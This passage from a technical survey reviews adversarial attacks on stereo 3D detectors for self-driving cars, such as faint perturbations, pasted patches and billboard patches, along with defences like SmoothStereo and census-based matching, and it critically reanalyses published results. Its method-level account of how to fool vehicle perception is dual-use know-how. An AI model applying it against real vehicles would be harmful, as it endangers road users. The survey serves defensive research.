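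With 600 scenes, differences of less than a percentage point could easily be chance, so the weakest attack had no clear effect on driving. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the effects on detection and on driving are "decoupled". That fits the weakest attack but is too strong for the others. When the vehicle moved right, the strongest attack roughly tripled collisions, from about 9 to 30 with DSGN and from about 17 to 56 with Stereo R-CNN, although the safe driving rate changed only slightly.

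### A patch 76 pixels wide

The second attack uses a round patch with a radius of 38 pixels, which covers about 1% of a KITTI image. A real disc that appeared this size from 15 metres away would be about 1.6 metres across. Zhang and colleagues optimised one patch for each detector to make that detector output ghost objects at chosen positions. During training they pasted the patch at random places, rotated it, and shifted it between the two images by a physically possible disparity.

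The tests used two kinds of patch placement. A random patch could land anywhere in the image, while an aimed patch landed at a random spot in the part that matched the manoeuvre, such as the right side for a move to the right.

A patch aimed at lane keeping reduced Stereo R-CNN's moderate AP3D only from 38.20% to 35.23%, but the safe driving rate for the same manoeuvre fell from 95.3% to 54.7%. Someone who looked only at AP3D would probably conclude that the attack had failed.

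| Stereo R-CNN | Patch | Path found | Collisions among those paths | Safe driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move left | None | 89.8% | 3.1% | 87.0% |
| | Random | 70.3% | 1.9% | 68.9% |
| | Aimed | 83.7% | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| Keep lane | None | 96.4% | 1.1% | 95.3% |
| | Random | 81.2% | 1.4% | 80.1% |
| | Aimed | 57.5% | 4.7% | 54.7% |
| Move right | None | 84.9% | 3.3% | 82.1% |
| | Random | 68.7% | 3.9% | 65.9% |
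| | Aimed | 74.4% | 4.2% | 71.2% |

Nearly all of that 40.6-point fall came from failed planning. Out of 600 scenes, the number in which the planner found no path rose from about 22 to 255, while the number with a collision rose from about 6 to 16. For moves to the left, the patches lowered the collision rate, so the whole loss of safety came from scenes in which planning failed.

The danger depends on what a vehicle does when it has no path. Jindi Zhang's thesis, *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022), which contains the same study, lists failed planning and collisions as the two most serious driving risks. But a real vehicle would probably brake, which is a nuisance on a quiet street, while on a fast road another car may hit it from behind. The experiment ends when planning fails, so it doesn't show which of these would happen. The 54.7% figure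 is better read as a measure of how often the vehicle could keep driving than of how often it would crash.

### Where the ghost objects appear

Zhang and colleagues explain both results by where the ghost objects appeared. AP3D penalises a ghost car on the pavement as much as one in the lane ahead, but only the one in the lane can block the vehicle's path. The faint perturbations produced many ghosts, almost all of them beside the road, while the patch produced very few, but some were directly in the vehicle's way.

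Another comparison supports this for the patch. When a randomly placed patch fell in the part of the image that matched the manoeuvre, Stereo R-CNN's safe driving rate averaged 74.4% across the manoeuvres. When the patch fell elsewhere, the rate was 90.1%, about the same as the 88.1% without any attack.

The direction of that difference makes sense, but the figures don't fit the main results. An average across the two groups should fall between 74.4% and 90.1%, yet the three random-patch results in the table above average 71.6%. The comparison may come from a separate set of trials. Aimed patches also did less harm than random ones in both lane changes, which is odd because Zhang and colleagues intended them as the stronger attack. Perhaps many of the aimed patches landed beyond the neighbouring lane.

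Zhang and colleagues suggest that perturbations create ghosts at the roadside because the regular texture of a road surface is harder to turn into a car than trees or buildings are. To test this, they edited an image to cover the roadside with road texture. Under the strongest perturbation, both detectors produced ghosts at the roadside in the original image but not in the edited one.

The texture explanation is plausible, but this test is weak support for it. The published examples show only one scene for each detector, without a count over many scenes. The edit also removed everything else at the roadside, including upright shapes that a detector could mistake for part of a car. It is also unclear from the description whether the researchers recalculated the perturbation for the edited image. If they pasted the road texture over an image they had already attacked, they would have erased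 the perturbation along with the trees, and the ghosts would have disappeared whatever their cause.

Two other differences probably contribute to the gap between detection and driving results. First, the planner's path ends after 15 metres, whereas AP3D also counts distant cars, whose boxes fail after tiny disparity errors. Second, a planner can often tolerate a car placed a metre too far away, but KITTI counts that car as missed and its box as a false positive. Zhang and colleagues saw real objects' boxes drift slightly under the perturbation.

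The attacks also had different goals. The patch was designed to create ghosts, while the perturbation only had to increase the total loss, which it could do most easily wherever the image was easiest to change. An attacker who can alter every pixel could instead try to create one ghost in the lane ahead or make the detector miss the car in front. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this, so their finding of limited harm to driving applies to perturbations without such a specific goal and can't be extended to faint perturbations in general.

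### Is DSGN more robust?

Zhang and colleagues recommend DSGN over Stereo R-CNN because it was more accurate and withstood both attacks better. The driving results support this. With DSGN, the patches changed the safe driving rate by less than half a point for every manoeuvre, and the strongest perturbation did less harm than with Stereo R-CNN.

On detection, the case is much weaker. DSGN's score fell almost to zero after three of the smaller perturbation steps. A random patch also cost DSGN more than it cost Stereo R-CNN:

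| Moderate AP3D | No attack | Random patch | Aimed patch, across manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSGN | 52.98% | 48.20% | 50.77–51.63% |
| Stereo R-CNN | 38.20% | 37.07% | 35.23–38.02% |

DSGN may also have faced a weaker patch. Zhang and colleagues used the same step size and number of training rounds for both patches so that they would be equally optimised. But the two detectors have different losses, so settings that work well against one may work badly against the other. A fairer test would tune the attack separately for each detector until it stopped improving.

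They attribute DSGN's resistance to spatial pyramid pooling, a module that averages features over regions of several sizes and combines the results. To test this, they optimised a single patch against both detectors, pasted it onto an image of random noise, and measured how much each layer's features changed. In Stereo R-CNN, the affected area spread in the deeper layers until it filled almost all of the image region they examined. In DSGN, it grew slightly and then shrank back to the size of the patch after the pooling module.

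This shows where one patch disturbs the features of a noise image, but not that the pooling module prevents ghost objects on a road. Testing this directly would mean removing the module from DSGN, or adding one to Stereo R-CNN, then retraining the detector and attacking it again.

There is also evidence against the explanation. PSMNet, whose feature extractor DSGN adapted, also has a spatial pyramid pooling module, but the patches in *DepthVanish* fooled it on 55% of the pixels they covered. Pooling may limit how far a patch's influence spreads, but it evidently doesn't protect the depth estimate inside the patch.

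The different way DSGN produces bounding boxes could matter more. In Stereo R-CNN, a patch whose image features resemble a car's can trigger a proposal, and if the patch has a consistent disparity, it will also match perfectly in the detector's depth search. DSGN detects objects in a 3D grid, where a flat disc has little of the shape the detector was trained to recognise. No one has tested this explanation either.

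### Pasted patches and single frames

This study added its patches to the images digitally. They had no shadows, glare or blur, and random placement could put one in the sky or across a parked car. To reproduce a patch in the middle of the lane, an attacker would need something to hold it up, such as a board or the back of a truck. The planner should avoid that object anyway, so some of the paths it lost in the study might be unsafe with a real patch.

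The planner also made each decision from one image pair. Real driving software tracks objects over time and may discard a ghost that appears in a single frame. That could weaken a perturbation whose ghosts jump around between frames, but a patch fixed to a wall would stay in view and might produce the same ghost repeatedly. The single-frame test can't show which effect is larger. In *Multi-Scenario Simulation of Machine Learning Based Vision Attacks in CARLA*, Huang, Ellis and Belguith describe a significant gap in what researchers know about attacks on vehicles in changing surroundings.

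The study is also limited in speed and distance. At its starting speeds, a vehicle covers the 15 metres to its goal in 1.1 to 2.5 seconds. The test therefore excludes the situations where stereo is weakest, in which a fast vehicle has to react to a car 40 or 60 metres away. An error that is harmless over 15 metres could be serious at that speed and distance.

### Small box errors that cause collisions

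Later work on planners supports the broader claim that detection scores are a poor measure of danger. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023), Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues altered the list of objects that a planner receives, without changing the images. In urban and highway scenes in the CARLA simulator, they found errors that made two planners fail even though the altered lists still scored very highly on several measures of perception quality. They did this without access to the planners' internal workings.

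These failures were isolated, in that similar errors did not generally cause the same failure. Ordinary detector noise is therefore unlikely to cause one by chance. An attacker working through the cameras would need fine control over the boxes to cause one, which no attack on a stereo detector has yet demonstrated.

*EMPERROR* (2024) tests errors closer to those detectors ordinarily make. It trains a generative model to imitate the mistakes of DETR3D, a detector that uses several cameras around a vehicle, and then searches for the plausible mistakes that do the most harm. These raised a planner's collision rate by up to 85% in relative terms, although the altered boxes were about as accurate as DETR3D's own, or more so. In some cases the planner accelerated needlessly and hit something, which is a more dangerous failure than the lost paths in Zhang's patch tests. The planner was a prototype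 that had learned by imitating recorded driving, and it may be easier to mislead than one that searches explicitly for a clear path.

### Later attacks on stereo detectors

Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues carried out the clearest later attack on a complete stereo detector in *CARLA-GEAR* (2024), a tool that generates simulated driving images for testing attacks and defences. They attacked seven networks, including Stereo R-CNN. They optimised patches for Stereo R-CNN using its parameters, then displayed them in the CARLA simulator on roadside billboards or the back of a truck. The simulator draws the patch as part of the scene, with the right perspective and lighting for each camera, so this test is more realistic than Zhang's pasted discs.

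Each of the ten situations had 50 test images. In the six with a single billboard, the change in Stereo R-CNN's moderate average precision ranged from a gain of 3.7 points to a loss of 11.6. Two of the three with a pair of billboards caused much larger losses, of 27 and 33 points. The patch on the truck changed the score by only 0.1 points. Since one attack appeared to improve detection, differences of a few points are probably noise.

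The truck result may not be reassuring. A wrong box would matter most for a truck directly ahead, and Zhang's patch experiment shows how little AP3D can reveal about that. Nesti and colleagues raise a similar concern about their 2D detectors, for which average precision indicated a small effect even though the patches visibly disturbed the output, and they call for measures designed for attacks. They did not connect Stereo R-CNN to a planner, so nobody knows how these billboards would affect a vehicle's path.

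Two other groups have studied parts of the same problem. One developed the first defence and attacked Stereo R-CNN to train and test it. The other, Zhao and colleagues, measured collisions in a full driving system but reported no detection score.

No published attack seems to target the newer detectors StereoDETR and DDStereo, or any of the smaller stereo detectors that Mu and colleagues cite, such as YOLOStereo3D and RTS3D. There also seems to be none on DSGN++, the 2022 successor to DSGN, in which Chen and colleagues changed how image features enter the 3D volume and added features seen from above. Those changes could alter how the detector responds to a patch, so results on DSGN may not carry over.

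No one appears to have attacked a complete pseudo-LiDAR detector either. This is the most surprising omission, because researchers already know several ways to corrupt the depth map the detector depends on. An attacker could run PGD on the end-to-end version by Qian and colleagues without needing a new method.

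## Adversarial training designed for stereo detectors

SmoothStereo appears to be the first defence built for a stereo 3D object detector. It is a form of adversarial training that also penalises changes in the detector's internal features. Sun, Rao and colleagues introduced it in *Counteracting Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (2020) and tested it on Stereo R-CNN. Against the strongest attack they tried, it recovered about a fifth of the lost AP3D, and even that figure is doubtful because the published tables contain errors. A 2022 version, SmoothStereoV2, adds smooth activation functions.

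### The min-max problem for two images

Adversarial training extends to a stereo pair by giving each image its own perturbation:

min over θ of max over δ_L, δ_R of L(x_L + δ_L, x_R + δ_R, θ; b_L, b_R, y)

Here x_L and x_R are the left and right images, b_L and b_R are the true boxes in each, and y is the class. Both perturbations must stay within the same budget ε, but they can differ. The training therefore covers the kind of separate perturbations that Wong and colleagues used against matching networks.

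Sun and colleagues argue that training on attacked pairs alone ignores the physical relationship between the two views. To use that relationship, they divide the detector into two parts and give each its own penalty. The first part has two "sibling" branches that process the left and right images, and the second is a single branch that combines their features to predict the 3D box, viewpoint and keypoints.

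### A penalty on left-right distance

The first penalty compares the outputs of the sibling branches, f_L and f_R:

d(x_L, x_R) = ‖f_L(x_L) − f_R(x_R)‖

L_b = | d(x_L + δ_L, x_R + δ_R) − d(x_L, x_R) |

The double bars stand for the sum of absolute values. The penalty is zero if the attack leaves the distance between the left and right outputs unchanged. This makes sense if the outputs are 2D boxes, because an object's two boxes differ mainly by its disparity. The penalty then in effect trains the network to keep the object at the same depth.

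Stereo R-CNN, by Li and colleagues, doesn't quite fit this description. It joins the left and right feature maps before it proposes any boxes, so even the left box depends on both images. The function f_L can depend on the left image alone only if it stands for the left feature map before the two are joined. But a car occupies different columns in the two maps, so subtracting one from the other compares the car partly with whatever is next to it. Wang and colleagues' 2024 feature-discrepancy attack shifts the right map by the disparity before comparing them, but SmoothStereo's formula contains no such shift.

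Sun and colleagues had a different concern. The network could satisfy the penalty by making its left and right outputs identical, which would destroy the information about depth. They therefore add a margin m inside both distances:

d(x_L, x_R) = ‖f_L(x_L) − f_R(x_R) + m‖

This doesn't seem to solve the problem. If the left and right outputs were identical both with and without the attack, both distances would equal ‖m‖ and the penalty would still be zero. The ordinary detection loss discourages identical outputs, because a network that produced them couldn't predict the true boxes.

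### A penalty on the fused features

The second penalty applies after the network has combined the two views. If f_M is the fused feature tensor, then

L_m = ‖f_M(x_L + δ_L, x_R + δ_R) − f_M(x_L, x_R)‖

This penalty has no margin, because the attacked features should equal the original ones. The total loss is L_o + L_b + L_m, where L_o is the original detection loss and L_b and L_m are the two penalties.

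### How the relaxation separates the two views

The first penalty contains norms inside an absolute value, which makes it awkward to minimise, and someone has to choose m. Sun and colleagues therefore replace it with an upper bound. The difference between the lengths of two vectors is never greater than the length of their difference, so

L_b ≤ ‖[f_L(x_L + δ_L) − f_R(x_R + δ_R) + m] − [f_L(x_L) − f_R(x_R) + m]‖

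The margin cancels. Grouping the left terms and the right terms, then applying the triangle inequality, gives

L_b ≤ ‖f_L(x_L + δ_L) − f_L(x_L)‖ + ‖f_R(x_R + δ_R) − f_R(x_R)‖

The first term of this bound keeps the left features steady and the second keeps the right features steady, so the bound no longer compares the left image with the right one. Any single-image network could use the same kind of penalty.

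The relaxed penalty can be larger for a harmless error than for a serious one. Suppose a car is 30 metres away and the left edge of its box is at column 600 in the left image and 587 in the right, a disparity of 13 pixels. If an attack moves both edges 2 pixels to the left, the disparity stays the same and the car appears only about 8 centimetres out of place sideways. The original penalty is 0 and the relaxed one is 4. If the attack instead moves the edges 1 pixel towards each other, the disparity falls to 11 and the car appears more than 5 metres too far away, but both penalties are 2.

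After the relaxation, only the penalty on the fused features still links the two views. It penalizes only changes to an intermediate result under attack, and has no explicit term for disparity or photometric consistency either.

### Penalising curvature

Next, Sun and colleagues split each change in the features into two parts, using a first-order Taylor expansion:

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖δ · ∇f(x)‖ + ‖f(x + δ) − f(x) − δ · ∇f(x)‖

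The first part is the change the gradient predicts. The second, the remainder, measures how far the network departs from that linear prediction. For the fused features, the first part adds the effects of δ_L and δ_R inside a single norm, so changes in the two images can reinforce or cancel each other.

Qin, Martens and colleagues introduced the remainder in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) and used it to train image classifiers. They wanted to prevent gradient obfuscation, in which a network learns a loss surface so jagged that its gradient misleads the attacker. Such a network withstands attacks with few steps, but stronger attacks still break it.

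In experiments on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small labelled images, ordinary adversarial training with one or two PGD steps produced classifiers with 0% accuracy under a strong attack. Four steps gave 45.9%, and sixteen gave hardly any more. A classifier trained with the curvature penalty reached 44.5% with only two steps. These results are a strong reason to try the penalty on a stereo detector, where each extra step takes a lot of computation.

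However, Qin and colleagues applied it to the loss, so their bound limits how much an attack can raise the loss. SmoothStereo applies it to features partway through the network. Keeping those features steady helps only to the extent that later stages don't magnify the remaining changes.

### The training loop

Sun and colleagues write L_h for the sum of the left, right and fused remainders, and L_∇ for the sum of the corresponding gradient terms. The final problem is

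min over θ of L_o + L_∇ + max over δ_L, δ_R of L_h

For each batch of image pairs, the training does the following:

1. Start with random perturbations δ_L and δ_R within the budget.
2. Adjust them over several steps to increase L_h.
3. Calculate L_∇ with the resulting perturbations.
4. Update the network's parameters to reduce L_o + L_∇ + L_h.

The simulated attacker therefore looks for the perturbations that make the features behave as non-linearly as possible, which may not be the ones that harm the detections most. This search produced a strong attack on AANet, as the 2022 tests below show, but neither paper reports a similar comparison for Stereo R-CNN.

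Adversarial training also can't change Stereo R-CNN's final depth search, which compares raw pixel colours and provides most of the detector's accuracy. The search has no trainable parameters, so training can only give it a better starting box.

The detector's training loss has no term for the search either, so an attack that maximises this loss disturbs the colour comparison only as a side effect. An attacker could target the comparison directly and try to make a wrong depth look like the best match, but Sun and colleagues did not test this.

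### Results on Stereo R-CNN

The 2020 tests used FGSM and a two-step version of PGD, with budgets of 0.7 and 2. These budgets are almost certainly on the 0 to 255 scale, because the later paper adds budgets of 2.55, 5.1 and 10.2, which equal 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 on the 0 to 1 scale. The baseline was ordinary adversarial training on FGSM or PGD images. The table gives AP3D for cars as printed in the paper.

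| Attack | Easy: no defence | Easy: ordinary training | Easy: SmoothStereo | Moderate: no defence | Moderate: ordinary training | Moderate: SmoothStereo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.10 | Not reported | Not reported | 34.44 | Not reported | Not reported |
| FGSM, ε = 0.7 | 40.52 | 41.95 | 45.51 | 32.94 | 30.62 | 31.01 |
| FGSM, ε = 2 | 26.21 | 40.15 | 41.43 | 21.35 | 30.57 | 31.63 |
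| PGD, ε = 0.7 | 22.52 | 27.47 | 24.88 | 18.88 | 20.08 | 20.90 |
| PGD, ε = 2 | 9.60 | 14.39 | 18.11 | 7.61 | 10.38 | 12.42 |

Both kinds of training help most against FGSM with the larger budget. Against PGD with the same budget, SmoothStereo nearly doubles the undefended score for easy cars, but the detector still loses two thirds of its original accuracy.

SmoothStereo's advantage over ordinary adversarial training is small and inconsistent. Under PGD with a budget of 0.7, SmoothStereo scores 24.88 on easy cars and ordinary adversarial training scores 27.47. Across four attacks and three difficulty levels, SmoothStereo scores higher in eight of twelve comparisons, and its average lead over all twelve is about half a point. The paper does not report repeated training runs, so a difference of that size could be due to chance. Under the weakest attack, both defended detectors score lower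 on moderate cars than the undefended one.

### Scores that can't be right

The tables also contain results that KITTI's definitions rule out. The bird's-eye-view score ignores errors in height, so it should never be lower than AP3D, but it is lower in every row with an attack. On unaltered images it is higher, as expected, and both scores are close to those that Li and colleagues originally reported.

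The table below gives the scores for easy cars under PGD with a budget of 2. AOS (average orientation similarity) is KITTI's combined score for 2D boxes and headings.

| Score, as printed | No attack | No defence | Ordinary training | SmoothStereo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D average precision | 99.28 | 53.01 | 54.46 | 55.29 |
| AOS | 98.42 | 51.48 | 53.37 | 53.47 |
| AP3D | 54.10 | 9.60 | 14.39 | 18.11 |
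| Bird's-eye view | 68.24 | 3.82 | 5.84 | 6.82 |

The simplest explanation is that someone swapped the last two columns in the attacked results. This would also explain why, as printed, FGSM with a budget of 0.7 barely affects AP3D for moderate cars (34.44 to 32.94) but cuts their bird's-eye-view score from 46.84 to 12.19. With the columns swapped back, AP3D falls to 12.19 and the bird's-eye-view score to 32.94, which is more plausible because AP3D is the stricter measure.

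Results from Zhang and colleagues support the same conclusion, although for a different detector. A single PGD step of 0.4 removed about 69% of DSGN's AP3D for easy cars. FGSM with a budget of 0.7 removed 25% of Stereo R-CNN's score as printed, or 71% if the columns are swapped.

If the columns are swapped, the defence is weaker in absolute terms. Under PGD with a budget of 2, AP3D for easy cars would fall from 54.10 to 3.82, and SmoothStereo would raise it only to 6.82. But its advantage over ordinary training would be slightly more consistent, with higher scores in ten of twelve comparisons and an average gain of 1.4 points.

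A swap doesn't explain why AOS exceeds 2D average precision in three of SmoothStereo's twelve results. This should be impossible, because KITTI calculates AOS by weighting each correct 2D detection by the accuracy of its heading, and the weight is at most 1. For moderate cars under FGSM with a budget of 2, for example, AOS is 74.83 and 2D average precision is 72.64. None of the results for ordinary training has this problem.

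The suspected swap does not affect the 2D scores, which show very little recovery from PGD, the strongest attack. PGD lowered the 2D average precision for easy cars by 46 points, and SmoothStereo restored 2.3 of them.

### Smooth activation functions

Sun, Yao and colleagues (2022) introduced SmoothStereoV2 in a longer journal paper with the same title. It changes the activation function, the operation a network applies to each number between layers. Most stereo networks use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its gradient jumps from 0 for negative inputs to 1 for positive ones. Stereo R-CNN has 34 ReLU layers and AANet has 11.

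The jump is awkward for a defence that penalises curvature, and Qin and colleagues avoided ReLU from the start because their method assumes a smooth loss. SmoothStereoV2 replaces it during defence training with one of four smooth functions: SoftPlus, ELU, GELU or Swish. SoftPlus has an adjustable parameter, β:

SoftPlus(x) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βx))

The gradient of softplus is 1 / (1 + e^(−βx)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as x increases. A larger β makes this rise steeper and brings the function closer to ReLU. For an input of −1, the gradient is 0.27 when β is 1 and practically zero when β is 15.

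Sun and colleagues argue that ReLU discards information about faint perturbations because its output and gradient are both zero for negative inputs. A small β preserves more of this information, so they recommend it when the training perturbations are faint. When the perturbations are strong, they recommend a larger β so that training doesn't move the network too far from its original state.

Their tests on AANet partly support this rule. With a training budget of 0.7, a β of 1 did well, especially against stronger FGSM attacks. With a budget of 10.2, it did worst of the five values tested, and 15 did best. The larger budget also gave much better results overall.

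The best setting was therefore the one closest to ReLU, which is some evidence against the idea that smoothness itself provides the protection. A simpler explanation may be that a large β does well mainly because it disturbs the trained network less. Sun and colleagues start from a network trained with ReLU and adjust it for only a few epochs on hundreds of attacked images. For an input of 0, ReLU outputs 0, but SoftPlus with a β of 1 outputs 0.69. Differences like this occur at every layer, so the existing parameters no longer fit. With a β of 15, the difference is at most 0.05.

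The results for GELU don't fit the theory well either. Sun and colleagues expected it to preserve less useful information than the other smooth functions, but it performed very well on the KITTI 2012 stereo images.

Work on classifiers gives some support for smooth activations. When Qin and colleagues replaced ReLU with SoftPlus in ordinary adversarial training, accuracy under their strongest attack rose from 46.9% to 49.8%. The same change made almost no difference with TRADES, another training method. These classifiers used SoftPlus throughout, including when the training attacks were calculated. SmoothStereoV2 instead trains its smooth network on perturbations calculated for the original ReLU version, so the smooth network is never trained on perturbations designed for it.

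### Tests on AANet

Sun and colleagues tested AANet under much more demanding conditions than Stereo R-CNN, with 40 attack steps and five budgets from 0.7 to 10.2, and measured the average absolute disparity error. With a budget of 10.2 on KITTI's 2015 images, FGSM raised the undefended network's error to about 17, PGD to about 81, and the perturbations that maximise curvature to 88.55. The last figure is evidence that SmoothStereo's simulated attacker produces damaging perturbations, at least for a matching network.

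The error on unaltered images was 11.17, which is far too high if the unit is pixels. Wong and colleagues found that AANet got only 1.33% of pixels wrong on the same dataset. For the error to average 11 pixels, each of those few would have to be off by hundreds, more than the network can output. Perhaps the average includes pixels for which KITTI has no true disparity. Whatever the cause, these figures can't be converted into depth errors or compared with D1 errors elsewhere.

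They can still show whether the defence helps. Most of SmoothStereoV2's errors under FGSM were below 15 after training with a budget of 10.2, but they were usually above 20 after training with a budget of 0.7. If these results come from the same images as the undefended tests, training on the faint perturbations made AANet perform worse against FGSM than it did with no defence.

The attacks with small budgets were also weaker than one would expect from 40 steps. For a budget of 0.7, each step changed a pixel value by 0.01275, so 40 steps could move it by at most 0.51. The attack starts at a random point between −0.7 and 0.7, so reaching the most damaging value could require a change of up to 1.4.

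SmoothStereoV2 doesn't slow the network down at inference. Sun and colleagues averaged AANet's running time on KITTI 2012 images over six trials and found no meaningful change. This is unsurprising, since convolutions take up most of the running time and the penalties apply only during training. The test didn't measure the time or compute needed for training.

### How far the tests can be trusted

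Two PGD steps are too few to show that a detector is robust. Qin and colleagues trained classifiers with one or two steps, and these appeared robust until a stronger attack reduced their accuracy to zero. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) presents a linearity penalty as a way to prevent a similar collapse, known as catastrophic overfitting.

A stronger attack might favour SmoothStereo. In one comparison by Qin and colleagues, ordinary adversarial training beat the curvature penalty by 56.8% to 54.2% under a weak attack, but trailed it by 48.8% to 51.1% under the strongest. If the same happened with Stereo R-CNN, the 2020 tests would understate SmoothStereo's benefit. It is also possible that both methods would fail under a stronger attack and that the 2020 tests did not reveal this.

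The existing results give some reason for doubt. If the loss surface is perfectly linear within the budget, a single FGSM step finds the worst perturbation. SmoothStereo should bring the detector's loss closer to linear, yet with a budget of 2, its reported AP3D for easy cars is 41.43 under FGSM and 18.11 under two-step PGD. One possible explanation is that the loss is still far from linear. Comparing the size of the remainder before and after training would settle this, but neither paper reports it.

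The other possibility is that the test perturbations came from a different network than the one being tested. Neither paper states clearly whether the researchers recalculated the perturbations for each defended detector. If they calculated them on the original Stereo R-CNN, the tests measured only how well attacks transfer to the retrained version. An adaptive attack would use the defended detector's own gradients, take many more steps from several random starts, and try different losses, including one aimed at the depth search.

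It is also unclear which images the later scores for Stereo R-CNN cover. The 2020 paper names KITTI's object detection benchmark, which has thousands of labelled images. The 2022 paper describes combining KITTI's 2012 and 2015 stereo sets, which are much smaller and meant for testing disparity estimates.

The 2020 paper doesn't report how well the defended detector works on unaltered images. The 2022 paper argues that good results under weak attacks guarantee accuracy on unaltered images, but it doesn't measure that accuracy. Adversarial training can reduce it substantially. When Qin and colleagues trained a classifier on ImageNet, a large image dataset, for a budget of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, its accuracy on unaltered images was 51.2%, compared with 64.1% for ordinary adversarial training. Liu and colleagues tried patch training on two stereo matching networks, and it ruined both.

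Stereo detectors may be especially prone to this problem. The estimated position of a distant car depends on a fraction of a pixel of disparity, which appears as slight differences in brightness. A network that has learned to ignore faint changes in its input might therefore locate distant cars less precisely.

All the attacks in both papers change pixels digitally and independently in the two images. Neither paper tests a patch, a physical object or any perturbation that looks the same to both cameras. There is little reason to expect training against changes of 2 or even 10 grey levels to protect against attacks like the whole-car texture by Zhao and colleagues, which can change a pixel by far more and looks consistent from both viewpoints.

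## Defences that change the matching step or check its output

Other defences change how a network matches the two images, or check its output for signs of an attack. Researchers have tested the matching changes only on disparity maps, and most of the output checks only on single-camera or LiDAR systems. No published test of either kind seems to use a complete stereo 3D detector.

### Fine-tuning on attacked images

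The simplest defence that Wong and colleagues tried was to blur the images, which might erase a faint perturbation. Blurring over 3 by 3 pixels made the errors worse on both attacked and unaltered images, because it removes the fine detail that matching depends on.

They then fine-tuned trained networks on a mixture of unaltered images and images attacked with one-step FGSM. Berger and colleagues did the same with their universal tile, adding it to about half of the training inputs. The table gives D1 errors for a perturbation budget of 0.02 on the 0 to 1 scale. "Known" perturbations are those used in training, and "new" ones are calculated afterwards for the fine-tuned network.

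| Network and attack | Before fine-tuning | After, known perturbations | After, new perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet, one-step | 97.33% | 2.74% | 13.84% |
| DeepPruner, one-step | 59.86% | 3.33% | 21.39% |
| PSMNet, universal tile | 87.72% | 2.96% | 35.75% |
| DeepPruner, universal tile | 52.74% | 2.83% | 31.54% |
| AANet, universal tile | 48.43% | 3.62% | 25.54% |

The last column matters most, since an attacker can recalculate the perturbation. By that measure, fine-tuning removes between 40% and 86% of the error.

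Training on stronger perturbations didn't always produce a better defence. After fine-tuning with a budget of 0.002, DeepPruner got 13.01% of pixels wrong under new attacks with a budget of 0.02, a lower error rate than after fine-tuning at the full budget. Wong and colleagues suspect that networks trained on strong perturbations overfit to the appearance of that noise.

Fine-tuning barely reduced accuracy on unaltered images. With the smallest budget, the D1 errors of PSMNet and AANet hardly changed, and with the largest they rose by about 0.4 percentage points. Image classifiers usually lose more accuracy. Wong and colleagues attribute this to classifiers' reliance on patterns learned in training, because adversarial training alters the low-level filters that detect those patterns. Stereo matching differs, they argue, because the two images alone determine the depth of any textured surface.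 Some stereo networks also compare the views with a built-in correlation that training can't remove, so they only have to learn to discount the noise.

PSMNet doesn't fit this explanation well, because it kept its accuracy despite having no built-in measure of similarity. The D1 error may also be too coarse to show the loss. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned PSMNet on images attacked with three steps of PGD. On unaltered images, the share of pixels wrong by more than 3 pixels rose only from 0.16% to 0.66%, but the share wrong by more than 1 pixel rose from 2.00% to 8.04%. The average error grew by 0.18 pixels, about as much as a detector can tolerate for a car 40 metres away. Some of this may be because the two versions had trained on different images. Even so, stereo networks probably do trade accuracy for robustness, and lose enough of it to affect distant boxes.

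Wong and colleagues used new attacks that took only a single step, which is a weak test. Cheng and colleagues used 20 steps and still got encouraging results. With separate changes to each image and a budget of 0.03, the fine-tuned PSMNet had 4.14% of pixels wrong by more than 3 pixels, compared with 89.91% before fine-tuning. However, small patches still caused large errors in the fine-tuned networks.

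### Comparing pixels with their neighbours

Cheng and colleagues suspected that the learned features networks use for matching were the weak point, so they replaced them with the census transform, a much older technique that records only whether each pixel's neighbours are darker than it is. Wang and colleagues later attacked early layers successfully, which supports that suspicion.

A 3 by 3 patch might have grey levels of 52, 60 and 71 in the top row, 48, 55 and 90 in the middle row, and 40, 57 and 83 in the bottom row. Its code has a 1 for each neighbour at least as bright as the centre, 55, and a 0 for each darker one, which gives 01101011. If the other camera's exposure makes the whole patch 6 levels brighter, the code stays the same. The matching cost is the number of bits that differ between two codes, so here it is zero.

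Now suppose an attacker can change every value by up to 5 levels, or about 0.02 on the 0 to 1 scale. The difference between the centre and a neighbour can then change by up to 10 levels. The neighbours at 52, 60, 48 and 57 are close enough to the centre's 55 for the attacker to choose their bits, but the other four bits can't change. If the attacker alters the two images separately, the correct match can differ in up to four of the eight bits. If both views must change in the same way, their bits flip together and the cost stays at zero.

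The attacker can still make a wrong match look better. On smooth asphalt, neighbouring pixels differ by only a few intensity levels, so the attacker can change any bit of a patch's code and can give a wrong patch the same code as the right one.

The full network compares codes from windows of nine sizes, from 3 to 11 pixels wide, and passes the costs to learned aggregation layers. A separate branch extracts features from the left image alone to help with hidden areas, reflections and transparent objects. The table shows the share of pixels whose disparity is wrong by more than 3 pixels under 20-step attacks. The attack budgets are presumably on the 0 to 1 scale.

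| Network | Unaltered images | Same change in both views, ε = 0.03 | Same change in both views, ε = 0.06 | Separate changes, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census network | 0.27% | 3.75% | 6.17% | 11.29% |
| Census network without left-image features | 0.32% | 2.46% | 8.05% | 16.30% |
| PSMNet with adversarial training | 0.66% | 1.40% | 3.08% | 4.14% |
| Census network with adversarial training | 0.52% | 1.39% | 2.00% | 3.99% |

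Without adversarial training, the census network did far better than the original PSMNet, which got 54.80% of pixels wrong under the weakest of these attacks. Adversarially trained PSMNet did better than both. Combining the two defences helped most when counting pixels wrong by more than 1 pixel. Under separate changes, the combination got 22.93% of pixels wrong by this measure, compared with 36.50% for adversarially trained PSMNet. Against small patches, the census network was much more robust than the adversarially trained networks.

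The census network is modestly less accurate on unattacked images. On KITTI's 2015 stereo test, its error was 2.39%, compared with 2.32% for PSMNet and 1.65% for LEAStereo. It was more accurate on unfamiliar scenes. After training only on synthetic images, it got 6.31% of pixels wrong on KITTI, while the three learned-feature networks got between 10.48% and 31.55% wrong.

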